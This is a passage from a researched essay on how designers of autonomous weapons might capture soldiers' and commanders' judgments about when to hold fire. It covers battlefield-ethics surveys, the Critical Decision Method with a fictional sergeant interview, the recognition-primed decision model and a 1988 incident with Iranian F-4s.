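An experiment can test whether someone can tell a gun from a phone, but it can't show whether he cares about the person holding the phone. In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team asked troops in Iraq about battlefield ethics for the first time. JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reported that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The advocacy group Human Rights First reported that 17% in each service thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

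Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report more figures for the 1,320 soldiers. Thirteen percent said they had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily, and 6% said they had needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant. Eleven percent said members of their unit modified the ROE to accomplish the mission, and 6% said members ignored them. Only 44% said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. The next year's survey produced similar numbers.

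Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the scoring scheme for simulated missions, used the 2006 survey to argue for armed robots. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he writes that soldiers' average compliance with the laws of war "leaves much to be desired", though he acknowledges individual exceptions. He does not expect robots to be perfect, but he is convinced they will "eventually be able to perform more ethically than human soldiers."

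The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of ethical standards. It is much weaker evidence about how they compare with machines, because it recorded soldiers' attitudes and the mistreatment they admitted to, not how often they shot the wrong person, and it included no machines. It is also a reason not to copy the average soldier, and Arkin's software starts from the law and the rules of engagement instead.

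These attitudes may change fairly easily. Warner and colleagues evaluated a 60-to-90-minute course for one brigade in Iraq, in which leaders discussed film clips with their own soldiers. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% in a sample surveyed before the course to 59% in another sample surveyed afterwards. Reports of unnecessary damage to property fell from 14% to 5%. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, and some soldiers may just have learned what their leaders wanted to hear. Still, a designer who surveyed this brigade in August 2007 and again the following spring would have recorded quite different values from much the same people.

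### When experience can be trusted

Long service doesn't prove that someone is an expert. Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein, who wrote the Army report on knowledge elicitation with MacGregor, is known for studying its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular cues to what is going on, and enough practice and good feedback for the person to learn those cues.

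An experienced firefighter's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A trader's hunch about a share price probably fails the first, since the price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. People cannot feel whether an intuition comes from skill, so their confidence in it doesn't show whether it can be trusted.

Decisions to hold fire only partly meet these conditions. Real cues to an attack exist, but attackers hide them, and cues that worked in one valley may fail in the next. The feedback is worse because it is lopsided. A soldier who holds fire on an attacker usually finds out at once, but a soldier who spares someone seldom learns whether he was right, and one who shoots may not stay to learn who the man was. Soldiers therefore learn more vividly from misses than from false alarms, which would tend to push their criterion towards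 firing. The snipers on the Afghan border were unusual in getting a fairly clear answer about the girl.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true. A unit that counts everyone it shoots as an enemy would get similarly false confirmation of its judgment.

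Kahneman and Klein also note that professionals are often expert at some parts of their job and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Soldiers are probably best at spotting weapons, because on a range or in a simulator they can learn immediately whether they were right. They get much poorer feedback on reading intentions, and may get none on weighing a child's life against the team's, because what happens next does not show whether the choice was right. A designer could reasonably trust a sergeant's judgment on spotting weapons but look elsewhere for how to weigh those lives.

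### Best performers, panels and second thoughts

One option is to test many soldiers and copy the best. This suits weapon detection if the designer scores hits as well as false alarms, because a soldier who never fires has no false alarms. But it takes many trials. Correll's game showed each player 50 unarmed men. Even a player who shot none of them could have an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate he would shoot more than 50 of the 980 harmless people in the earlier example. To establish that a soldier's rate is below 1%, a tester would need to show him about 300 harmless targets if he made no mistakes, and more if he made any.

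Researchers who study experts in the field often have no performance scores, so they ask colleagues who is good. Kahneman and Klein cite firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread so far if a particular captain had been there. This works when colleagues can see the results. Soldiers can see who froze under fire, but they are much less likely to see who correctly left a stranger alone, so a reputation for good judgment may partly reflect aggression. Researchers who use peer nomination would need to ask specifically about restraint.

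Another option is to average the judgments of a panel of soldiers, which should remove some of the noise caused by inconsistency. Inconsistency made clinicians less accurate in a 1970 study by Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe. Twenty-nine clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time.

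A panel would not remove errors that its members share, such as a lower threshold for shooting people of one race. It also would not settle moral disagreement, which *Where are we?* (Ellis, 2013), a thesis at the US Army's staff college, treats as pervasive in the profession. Most panels drawn at random from the soldiers surveyed in 2006 would have had no majority for treating non-combatants with dignity and respect. A designer who used a panel would have to decide whose votes counted, and should record the dissent as well as the average.

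The remaining option is to copy the judgments soldiers endorse on reflection. A researcher would show them their own decisions, including the mistakes, and ask which ones they would want a machine to repeat. Few people would endorse a lower threshold for shooting people of one race once they saw it in their scores. The sniper team did something similar when they agreed that they should have a different plan for the next civilian. This seems the best option for weighing lives, because a soldier can disown a choice he made from fear or habit.

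Relying on what soldiers endorse has problems too. A soldier may endorse something in a quiet room that is impossible under fire, though this matters less for a machine, which doesn't need courage to act. More seriously, people may endorse whatever sounds respectable. When Correll and colleagues asked officers about their racial attitudes in an anonymous questionnaire, several refused to answer and others said they would not answer honestly. So a researcher would want to compare what soldiers endorse with what they do, and ask them about the differences.

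### Commanders with time and context

Soldiers could fairly object that these tests measure the wrong thing. Pressing a button within a second of seeing a photograph is very different from commanding a patrol that has watched a village all morning. A commander can wait, move to cover, ask for another view or send someone to talk, but a player in the game can do none of these.

Some researchers accept part of this objection. James, James and Vila argue in *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016) that button-press studies give limited insight into how officers behave in the field, and they used far more realistic simulators instead. Stelter and colleagues list this study among those that found the racial bias reversed. If a change of apparatus can reverse a bias, designers should not treat a score from a button-press study as a measure of a fixed trait.

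*Shoot, Don't Shoot*, a book for the Australian air force by Maclean (2017), takes the objection further. Maclean treats a decision to fire as a long series of choices, and by the last few seconds it may be too late to prevent a disaster. One of his cases, the *Vincennes*, makes the objection less reassuring for soldiers, because the crew worked as a team, with sensors and a few minutes to decide, and still killed 290 people. But a reaction-time test could not have shown where they went wrong. Investigators had to reconstruct what each person knew and believed as the aircraft approached.

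## Interviewing a commander about one incident: the Critical Decision Method

The Critical Decision Method (CDM) is an interview that reconstructs what one experienced person knew and believed during one real incident. Gary Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on his website. Klein and MacGregor described the procedure in their 1988 report, and by then Klein's company had also used it with tank platoon leaders, paramedics and design engineers.

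### Why the interviewer asks about an incident

The method descends from the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. Flanagan's researchers asked people to describe specific occasions when someone had done a job notably well or badly, and sorted many such reports to find out what the job required. Klein's team also asked about real incidents, but focused on what people were thinking during them.

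Klein and MacGregor also wanted incidents that were unusual but not completely new, and that the person handled well only because of his experience. Experts can say little about routine work. A completely new problem turns an expert into a novice, so his answers show how he reasons in general but reveal little of his expertise.

The interviewer starts with one incident because asking for general rules first might only produce the beginner's rules that the Dreyfus brothers warned about. A sergeant who has to explain what he did about one man on a roof will probably mention things that no rule covers. The guide for fire commanders still includes a question about what rule the officer was following when he made his choice. If he was following none, the interviewer asks whether the situation resembled an earlier one.

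### The procedure

An interview with a fire commander took about two hours and went over the same incident several times.

1. The interviewer and the commander choose an incident, preferably from the last three months, in which experience made a difference. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered such incidents well even after a year or more, and the sample account they print was eighteen months old. They also look for errors, because a mistake shows what the commander needed to know.
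2. The commander tells the whole story. The interviewer interrupts only to clear something up, which keeps her own ideas out of the account and makes her seem less like an interrogator.
3. They build a timeline of what happened and what the commander knew at each point, and he draws a map. If he cannot remember clock times, the order and rough length of events will do. Going back over the events also revives details, as psychologists had already found with eyewitnesses.
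4. The interviewer asks about each change in how he read the situation. New information may fill out his picture and make his goals more specific, or it may overturn the picture so that he drops one goal for another.
5. She asks about each decision point, a moment when he could have done something else. It counts even if he never thought of the alternative, as long as another commander might have chosen it. This is useful for studying restraint, since a soldier who held fire may not remember deciding anything.
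6. She asks how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where he would have gone wrong. The fire commanders' guide also asks at what stage of his career the officer would not yet have known enough to decide well.

Klein and MacGregor group their questions, which they call probes, by the kind of information each one elicits. The examples here adapt their main types to the case of a patrol leader who held fire.

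| Probe | Example question |
|---|---|
| Options | What else could you have done at that point? |
| Cues | What did you see or hear that told you that? |
| Causal factors | What would have determined whether he could hit you from there? |
| Goal shifts | When did you stop trying to get home and start trying to deal with him? |
| Analogues | Did this remind you of an earlier incident, and how was it different? |
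| Errors | Did you misread anything? |
| Hypotheticals | What would have happened if you had fired straight away? |
| Desired data | What would you most have liked to know? |
| Images | Did you picture what he was about to do? |

Interviewers choose probes to suit the study. Klein's team asked paramedics what they could see and feel in a heart attack victim, but did not ask staff who ran computer systems about their senses. The hypothetical questions are probably the most valuable for studying restraint, because they reveal what would have made the soldier fire.

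These interviews can produce a list of cues in context. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, for example, identified 41 cues in interviews with thirty firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. Engineers rarely get this sort of detail. Klein (1993) complains in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that designers may learn the task, such as protecting an aircraft, but not the decision it involves, such as how to balance the nearest threats against the nearest friendly interceptor.

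### Other ways of asking

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. The researcher can give everyone the same problem and does not have to rely on their long-term memory. But putting thoughts into words may distort them. For combat, the method also needs a simulator, because researchers can't arrange a real ambush or reasonably ask a sergeant to narrate one as it happens.

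A repertory grid brings out the categories a person uses. The researcher might describe three people approaching a patrol and ask a soldier how two of them are alike and the third is different. If he says two are "in a hurry", he then rates everyone in the set on that scale. The resulting table of numbers is convenient for a programmer but leaves out the order of events. The number of possible trios also grows quickly, from 120 with ten people to 1,140 with twenty. Klein and MacGregor add that the method can force false opposites, because someone might think of the opposite of "ambiguous" as "things I understand" rather than "unambiguous".

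In a knowledge audit, the interviewer asks the expert for a short example of each of several kinds of expertise. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a version with nine questions, including one about times when the expert's own judgment conflicted with the data or equipment. An audit covers more of the job than an interview about a single incident, but in less depth. Some of the questions also invite boasting. In one, the interviewer says that experts notice patterns novices cannot see and asks for a time when the interviewee noticed something others missed, though the interviewer then asks whether he was right.

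### A worked example

The following interview is fictional. A sergeant was leading eight soldiers back along a canal at dusk when a man came out on a flat roof with what looked like a rocket launcher. The machine-gunner asked to shoot him. In his first account, the sergeant says only that he told the gunner to wait because it didn't feel right. The object turned out to be a length of pipe. The man put it down, and the patrol went home.

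The interviewer starts on the timeline. The sergeant thinks the incident lasted forty seconds, but his story covers only about ten. When she asks about the rest, he remembers that the man turned to face the patrol and that he told the gunner to take aim. He had left out this second decision, which went in the opposite direction from the first.

Then he draws the map and puts the patrol behind the canal bank. He had moved everyone there as soon as he saw the man, but had not thought this worth mentioning. She asks what he could see from the bank, and he says the man was watching his own feet and the object sagged at one end. When she asks what he already knew about the house, he recalls seeing a broken water tank on the roof that morning.

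She asks what would have made him give the order to fire. He says he would have fired if the man had knelt or levelled the object at them. She asks whether he would have waited as long without the canal bank, and he says no. He thinks a new sergeant would have stared at the object and forgotten to look at the man.

| Time | What the sergeant noticed | What he made of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
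| That morning | Broken water tank on the roof | Someone there might be doing repairs | Question about prior knowledge |
| 0 seconds | Man on the roof with a long object | Possible rocket launcher | First account |
| 0 seconds | Canal bank close by | The patrol could take cover and wait | Map |
| 5 seconds | Man watching his feet | Not looking for a target | Cue question |
| 10 seconds | Object sagging at one end | Perhaps not a launcher | Cue question |
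| 15 seconds | Man turning towards the patrol | Possible attack, so the gunner should aim | Timeline |
| 15 to 40 seconds | Man neither kneeling nor levelling the object | No reason to fire yet | Hypothetical question |
| 40 seconds | Man putting down a pipe | Harmless | First account |

The first account contained two of the eight rows, and an engineer who read only those might conclude that the sergeant was simply patient. The other six show that he waited because he had cover, and that he had a point in mind at which he would stop waiting. A robot might be able to wait longer, because nobody dies if it is hit, but someone would still have to decide whether it should.

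### Hindsight and reconstructed memory

The water tank is the most doubtful row in the table. By the interview, the sergeant knows the object was a pipe, and a broken tank explains why a man would carry one. He may have used this clue during the incident or fitted it into the story afterwards. His order to take aim is some evidence that he added it afterwards, since he would have had less reason to give that order if he already suspected repairs.

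In hindsight, a commander tends to tell the story as if every cue pointed to what turned out to be true. An interviewer can ask which cues pointed the other way, or stop the story before the end and ask what the commander expected to happen next. These questions help, but knowing the outcome can still influence his answers.

Klein and MacGregor think people remember critical incidents well partly because they have since thought about and discussed them. But discussion can change a memory, or lead a whole patrol to settle on one version. If soldiers interviewed separately use the same phrases, the interviewer should suspect that they have settled on a shared version. Recordings are a better check where they exist, as they did on the *Vincennes*.

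Interviewing people sooner should also help. In *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, two observers at command posts used the method during a large forest fire to interview seventeen very experienced members of the teams managing it. This would be much harder to do with an infantry patrol.

Working through all the probes can also mislead the interviewer into thinking she has the whole story. Klein and MacGregor warn that people given a list of headings to help them remember are poor at noticing what the list omits.

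### Reasons invented afterwards

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour and offer plausible theories instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

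Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of such reports depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report what they are attending to, especially during a task or immediately afterwards. They theorise when someone asks about causes they never attended to. The stocking study is consistent with this, because the shoppers had no reason to think about the stockings' position.

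If Ericsson and Simon are right, the sergeant's report that the man was watching his feet is better evidence than the sergeant's claim that he waited for that reason. CDM interviewers are right to ask so much about what people noticed. But they usually ask weeks or months after the incident, and they also ask why the commander rejected the other options, which invites him to theorise. Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions can have this effect in think-aloud studies, and the warning seems to apply to their own interviews too.

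### What soldiers may not want to say

Klein and MacGregor see an advantage in letting people tell the stories they are most proud of. In a study of restraint, this biases the results, because a soldier will more readily describe a man he was right to spare than one he was wrong to shoot. He may also choose a firefight over an afternoon when nothing happened, particularly if asked for his most serious incident. The interviewer can correct for this by asking about a time when he nearly fired.

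People may be reluctant to take part if someone could scrutinise their performance, according to *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Soldiers may also fear prosecution, and a researcher may be unable to promise that no court will see her notes.

This fear can show in the wording. A soldier who says "I perceived hostile intent" is using the language of the rules of engagement, and may be defending the shot instead of remembering it. The interviewer can ask what the man he shot at was doing with his hands. An account with no mistakes or doubts is another warning sign. She can also ask what mistakes other people make in that situation. That question is safer to answer, but it gets his opinion about others instead of an incident of his own.

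### The analyst's part

After the interview, an analyst has to sort the story into categories. Klein and MacGregor call this work "largely inferential". For example, the analyst decides whether the commander recognised the situation and acted at once or compared several options first, and whether new information changed his view or only added to it. In the sergeant's table, "no reason to fire yet" is the analyst's wording, since the sergeant said only what would have made him fire.

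Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, notes that the two main publications on the method give little guidance on how to analyse the interviews. Two analysts could follow the same interview procedure and produce different tables.

Researchers usually test for this by having two people code the same interviews independently. The simple percentage of agreement can flatter them, so many also calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement they would expect by chance, then:

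κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two analysts classify 100 decisions. Each labels 80 "recognised" and 20 "compared options", and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 68 by chance, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. They could easily disagree about most of the rarer cases, which may be the ones that matter in a study of restraint.

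Klein and MacGregor's report includes no figures of this kind, but they write that interviewees were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts. This suggests that the analysts understood what people told them, though a commander could approve an accurate record of a false memory. AHRQ's guide calls the reliability of the older critical incident technique questionable. Even if coders agreed perfectly, researchers would have to interview the same commander again to find out whether he would tell the same story.

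### Language models as interviewers

An interviewer has to listen to one answer while thinking of the next question. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) cites this mental load as a reason to have language models generate follow-up questions, and notes that most earlier work used the models before or after the interview. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) proposes an interviewer that runs on local models. That could suit an army, which would not want to send accounts of shootings to an outside company.

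Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how much such an interview reveals about a person's decisions. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten core questions and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their choices.

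The interviews did not help. GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person, while guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. Twenty-six people also answered a fixed set of four follow-up questions. For them, the score was 40.2% with the model's tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

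A third model then examined 453 wrong predictions to find the cause. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcripts did contain information about personality, and GPT-5's accuracy in guessing people's Myers-Briggs types rose from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that these interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies by which they decide.

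This study did not test CDM. Its participants were not experts, and the interviewer asked about broad areas of their psychology, whereas CDM asks about a decision of the kind the researcher wants to understand. The transcripts mostly lacked evidence like the sergeant's statement that he would have fired if the man had knelt. But an interviewer who let the sergeant talk about his values and career could easily end up with a similar transcript.

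Two parts of the study are worth copying with soldiers. In a separate audit, the model recorded the evidence in each transcript without seeing the person's answers, and it had to support every claim with a quotation that a program checked. An analyst could similarly code the sergeant's interview with the ending removed, so that knowing about the pipe could not influence how the analyst classified the earlier cues. Researchers could also hold back some of a soldier's incidents and ask someone who had read only the others to predict what he did. This would test the finished account better than asking the soldier whether he liked it.

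## What interviews with commanders and soldiers have recovered

When Klein's team first interviewed fire commanders, the commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options. The team had expected to hear how they chose between options, perhaps only two because a fire leaves so little time. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes the two puzzles the commanders' answer raised: how a commander could find a good course of action without listing several, and how he could judge it with nothing to compare it to.

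### The recognition-primed decision model

The team's answer was the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. On this account, an experienced person recognises a situation as typical of its kind. He then knows which goals make sense, which cues matter, what to expect next and how people usually respond. He looks for the first course of action that will work rather than the best one.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), a paper from a US Navy research program, describes three forms of this. In the automatic form, the person recognises the situation and does the obvious thing. In the verified form, he first imagines doing it to see whether anything would go wrong. In the serial form, he finds a flaw this way and either repairs the plan or drops it and tries the next most typical one. He may go through several options without comparing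 them with one another.

Suppose a car is coming too fast towards a checkpoint. A sergeant who thinks the driver has missed the sign might wave a flag at once. Or he might first imagine waving the flag, realise that the driver won't see it against the low sun, and fire a flare instead.

Klein's diagram of the model has a separate case for a commander who is unsure what is happening. The commander may build a story around each interpretation and ask which is more plausible. This case is the most relevant to restraint, because a soldier deciding whether to fire is often unsure whether he is looking at an attacker, even when he knows what he would do about one.

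### How often people compared options

The finding mattered to the US Army because its manuals taught the opposite. Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command*, quote a training standard that requires a tank platoon leader who meets the enemy to determine their strength, composition and disposition and report them immediately. In practice, the leader is busy protecting his own tank and giving orders to fire. The researchers estimate that even a cursory assessment would paralyse the platoon for several seconds, which could be long enough to take serious casualties.

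The fire study covered more than thirty incidents and 156 decision points, and the commanders made over 80% of these decisions in less than a minute. Three military studies followed.

Brezovic and colleagues studied 21 trainee tank platoon leaders and nine instructors at Fort Knox. One researcher rode in the platoon leader's tank during each exercise and interviewed him soon afterwards, so the study relied less on memory than the fire interviews did. For *A Knowledge Elicitation Study of Military Planning* (1990), Thordsen, Galushka and colleagues recorded five hours of staff planning at Fort Hood. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced people from cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system, which the *Vincennes* also carried.

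| Setting | Decisions coded | How often people compared courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders | 156 | Hardly ever, by their own account |
| Trainee tank platoon leaders | 55 | 33%, and in another 26% they compared interpretations of the situation |
| Army planning staff | 27 | 4% (one decision) |
| Cruiser crews | 80 | 5% |

The trainees were the only novices in the table, and they compared options far more than anyone else. This fits the model, in which people need experience to recognise what they are facing. But the groups come from different studies of different jobs. The researchers did not classify the instructors' strategies, because the instructors were not in command.

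The way researchers counted also lowers the figures. Klein includes decisions that commanders didn't notice making, so they can't have compared alternatives. Brezovic and colleagues also counted a decision as recognition-primed if the trainee considered several options one at a time or only had to judge the right moment. The low figures therefore show that people seldom compared options side by side, though they may often have thought of more than one.

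Klein reports that the recognition-primed decision model accounted for between 50% and 95% of experienced people's decisions across several occupations. He cites later work that supports it, including Pascual and Henderson's simulator study of British officers. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) lists four broad decision strategies in the current literature: recognition-primed, rule-based, analytical and creative. A soldier who holds fire because his orders forbid firing is probably using a rule-based strategy.

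### What the instructors saw that the trainees missed

Brezovic and colleagues sorted everything the trainees and instructors mentioned into sixteen categories, such as terrain, timing and the enemy's movements. By the second day of observation, the two groups mentioned the categories in nearly the same proportions (correlations of 0.92 or higher). The trainees' mistakes therefore did not come mainly from failing to notice things.

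The clearest difference between instructors and trainees was how often they considered what the enemy might do. Instructors mentioned possible enemy actions 107 times, and trainees 67 times. An instructor would say that if the platoon covered the flanks, the enemy would have to come quickly through the centre. Trainees talked about where their own tanks could go, and did not automatically consider how the enemy would respond.

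The instructors' interviews were longer, often much longer, which could have given them more time to speculate. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because they mentioned only about 10% more things in total. If the gap holds more generally, a list of cues would leave out much of what the instructors knew, since the trainees could have produced nearly the same list.

### Judging aircraft from a cruiser

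The Navy set up its research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, after the *Stark* was attacked and the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Kaempf and colleagues conducted 31 interviews using the Critical Decision Method and collected accounts of 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions.

Of these, 103 (56%) were about what was going on, not what to do. Hutchins and colleagues report that the crews reached about 87% of these assessments by feature matching, comparing what they saw with a kind of situation they already knew. They reached the other 13%, or about 13 assessments, by story building. When facts are missing or seem to contradict each other, a person builds a story by working out what could have caused them all.

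The idea of story building comes from research on jurors, who arrange the evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that fits it. People trust a story more if it accounts for the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative.

The other 80 decisions were about action, and crews intended only 20 of them to resolve the situation. They made 14 to get more information, 22 to manage their resources and 24 to get into a better position. An engineer who gave a machine only two choices, to fire or not to fire, would leave out most of what these crews did while holding fire.

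### Two F-4s over the Gulf

Klein retells in full one incident from a 1992 report he wrote with Kaempf and two others. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, an Aegis cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf in daylight. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and, instead of patrolling the coast, circled near the end of their runway. Each circle brought them closer to the ships. They turned on their search radars, and then the lead pilot locked his fire-control radar onto one of the ships, which pilots do before firing a missile.

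Klein writes that this counted as a hostile act and would have justified firing, though it looks more like hostile intent under the current US handbook's definitions. The captain held fire because his mission was to reduce hostilities and he did not believe the pilots were going to attack.

He reached this view by trying to imagine that the pilots were preparing to attack. He couldn't see why they would then fly around in plain view and announce themselves with their radars. They left the radars on even when circling away from the cruiser, although the Iranians had trouble maintaining these radars and normally used them as little as possible. All of this fitted an attempt to harass him instead.

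He also prepared in case he was wrong. His crew broke the radar locks and sent radio warnings. He told them to watch for a sudden turn away, which might mean that a pilot had released a missile, and he set a minimum distance at which he would engage. He did not lock his own radar onto the jets, for fear of provoking the pilots. His electronic warfare coordinator considered firing chaff to divert missiles, but realised that it might send them towards the flagship. Eventually the F-4s flew off.

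Klein says that nobody can call the captain right or wrong for not firing at the moment of the lock-on. The pilots' departure does not show what they intended. They may have been harassing the cruiser, or they may have meant to attack and left once they saw that it was ready.

### Which cues a program could use

Much of what the captain noticed was measurable.

| What the captain noticed or knew | What he made of it | Could a program use it? |
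|---|---|---|
| Jets circling in plain view, closer each time | Attackers would not make themselves so conspicuous | The radar track shows the circles, but someone has to supply the claim about attackers |
| Radars on even when flying away | A show, not preparation for an attack | Yes, from radar emissions and heading |
| Iranian trouble maintaining radars | They were using the radars for effect | Only if someone enters this fact and keeps it current |
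| Fire-control radar locked on | Grounds for firing | Yes, but taken alone it favours firing |
| Distance to the jets | Engage if they come too close | Yes, once someone chooses the distance |
| A sudden turn away (none occurred) | A missile might be on its way | Yes, from the track |

These cues are hard to interpret even when they can be measured. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with full information would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and judge its intent, and that two or three alone would not be enough. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more worrying, but many fly in between. A low aircraft may slow down to get better targeting information or for some harmless reason. Changes over time help more than a single reading, so the Navy's experimental display plotted each aircraft's history. Its designers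 left officers to decide whether to engage.

Copying the captain's conclusions as rules would be dangerous. If a program treated conspicuous aircraft as harmless, a pilot who learned the rule could attack with his radars on. The captain was less vulnerable to this trick because he assumed the best about the pilots' intentions but the worst about their weapons. An engineer would need to copy both parts of his reasoning, including the minimum distance.

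The usual way to program such a choice is decision analysis, and Klein uses this incident to argue against it. An analyst would estimate the probability *p* that the pilots were attacking. Let *a* be how much worse it would be to hold fire than to fire if they were, and *b* how much worse it would be to fire than to hold fire if they were only harassing. The captain should then fire if:

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

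If shooting down harassing pilots is as bad as failing to stop an attack, he should fire once he thinks an attack is more likely than not. If it is only a quarter as bad, he should fire once he thinks the probability of an attack is above 20%.

Klein calls this kind of analysis irrelevant because the captain was trying to build a plausible story about the pilots. Klein is probably right about what the captain was doing. The formula also treats the choice as final, whereas the captain could hold fire and still shoot later. But a machine that holds fire at one level of risk and shoots at another behaves as if somebody had chosen *a* and *b*. Klein's account of the incident gives no estimate of either value.

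### Whether anyone asked about the moral weighing

These studies recovered many cues and some stories, but very little about values. The standard interview probes cover topics such as cues, goals, options and errors. None addresses how much a stranger's life is worth compared with a comrade's, though this might come up under goals. The captain's wish to reduce hostilities came up as part of his mission, a value that came from his orders.

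The analysis recorded little about values either. None of the sixteen categories in the tank study covers law, civilians or right and wrong. The researchers built the categories from topics that came up repeatedly, and exercises between tank platoons gave people little reason to mention civilians. The published figures from the cruisers sort decisions by whether they were about the situation or the response, by the strategy people used and by the purpose of the action. Neither study shows how often anyone weighed one life against another.

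At least one such case did come up, during a withdrawal at Fort Knox. A platoon's tank broke down in an area the enemy would soon be able to fire on. When the company commander asked the trainee what he would do about the crew, the trainee ordered the other three tanks back to rescue them. His instructor immediately overruled him, saying that it was poor logic to risk three tanks for one and that he should have stayed where he was and covered the crew while they escaped on foot.

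Brezovic and colleagues list this under "tank crew rescue", one of eleven types of tactical problem. It is also a judgment about how much danger some soldiers should accept to save others, and people could reasonably disagree about it. An engineer who took only the instructor's answer would get a rule against going back, without knowing how many lives risked or saved would change it. The interviewer could have found out by asking, for example, whether one tank could go back, or what the trainee should do if the crew were wounded and could not walk.

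### People known for calming others

Klein and other colleagues came closer to studying restraint in 2015, when they studied "Good Strangers", soldiers and police officers known for calming tense encounters. Choosing people for this reputation avoids favouring the most aggressive ones, but an encounter can end calmly even if the soldier or officer misjudged the threat.

Calming someone is also a different skill from working out what he intends. The cruiser captain mostly inferred the pilots' intentions from a distance, although he kept his radar from locking on to avoid provoking them. A police officer who talks a frightened man into putting down a knife changes what the man is likely to do next. A specification that only sorts people into threats and non-threats, even correctly, leaves out the skill of calming them.

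### Whether the decisions were good

The main criticism of the RPD model is that it describes how experts decide without showing that they decide well. Klein acknowledges that researchers in this tradition, called naturalistic decision making, study tasks with no right answer and so treat the experts' strategies as the standard. They therefore have little way to discover that the experts are wrong.

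The criticism is serious for anyone who wants to copy these decisions. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the *Stark*'s captain held fire because he believed an approaching aircraft was not a threat, and the *Vincennes*'s captain fired because he believed the aircraft approaching his ship was a threat. The model could describe either decision as easily as it describes the one about the F-4s.

Some of the studies also show signs of poor judgment. At Fort Hood, almost 93% of the types of information the planners used were directly accessible to them, and they never asked the intelligence staff about enemy action. At Fort Knox, trainees often relied on earlier experiences, which helped only about half the time. One trainee placed his platoon to cover a single route because he remembered an attack that had succeeded there.

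Klein and his colleagues reply, among other things, that the critics have no better standard. A chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) argues that classical decision theory is the wrong test for most decisions. To calculate the best choice, people need clear goals and plenty of time, and a captain with two fighters closing on him has neither. Klein adds that decision aids built on classical methods were usually disappointing, because operators did not think the way the aids required and avoided using them.

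This shows that comparing options is often impractical, but not that the experts' alternative is good enough to build into a weapon, especially since a computer could compare thousands of options in the time available.

A better reply is that researchers can test the model's prediction that the first option an experienced person thinks of will usually be workable. Klein's team tested it with chess players, because researchers can rate a chess move independently of the player who thought of it. Klein reports that the results supported the prediction. But chess players get the practice and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein later said intuition needs, so their intuition should be much more trustworthy than a soldier's sense that a stranger is harmless.

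Simulators could provide a fairer test of restraint. The Navy program put six pairs of experienced officers through four scenarios, each lasting about 25 minutes and containing 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest. Its designers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, but experimenters could decide beforehand which aircraft would attack, without telling the officers. They could then run something like the F-4 incident many times, with the aircraft attacking in some runs, and count how often an officer who trusted his explanation of the pilots' behavior lost the ship.

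## Using memoirs, oral histories and firing-rate claims

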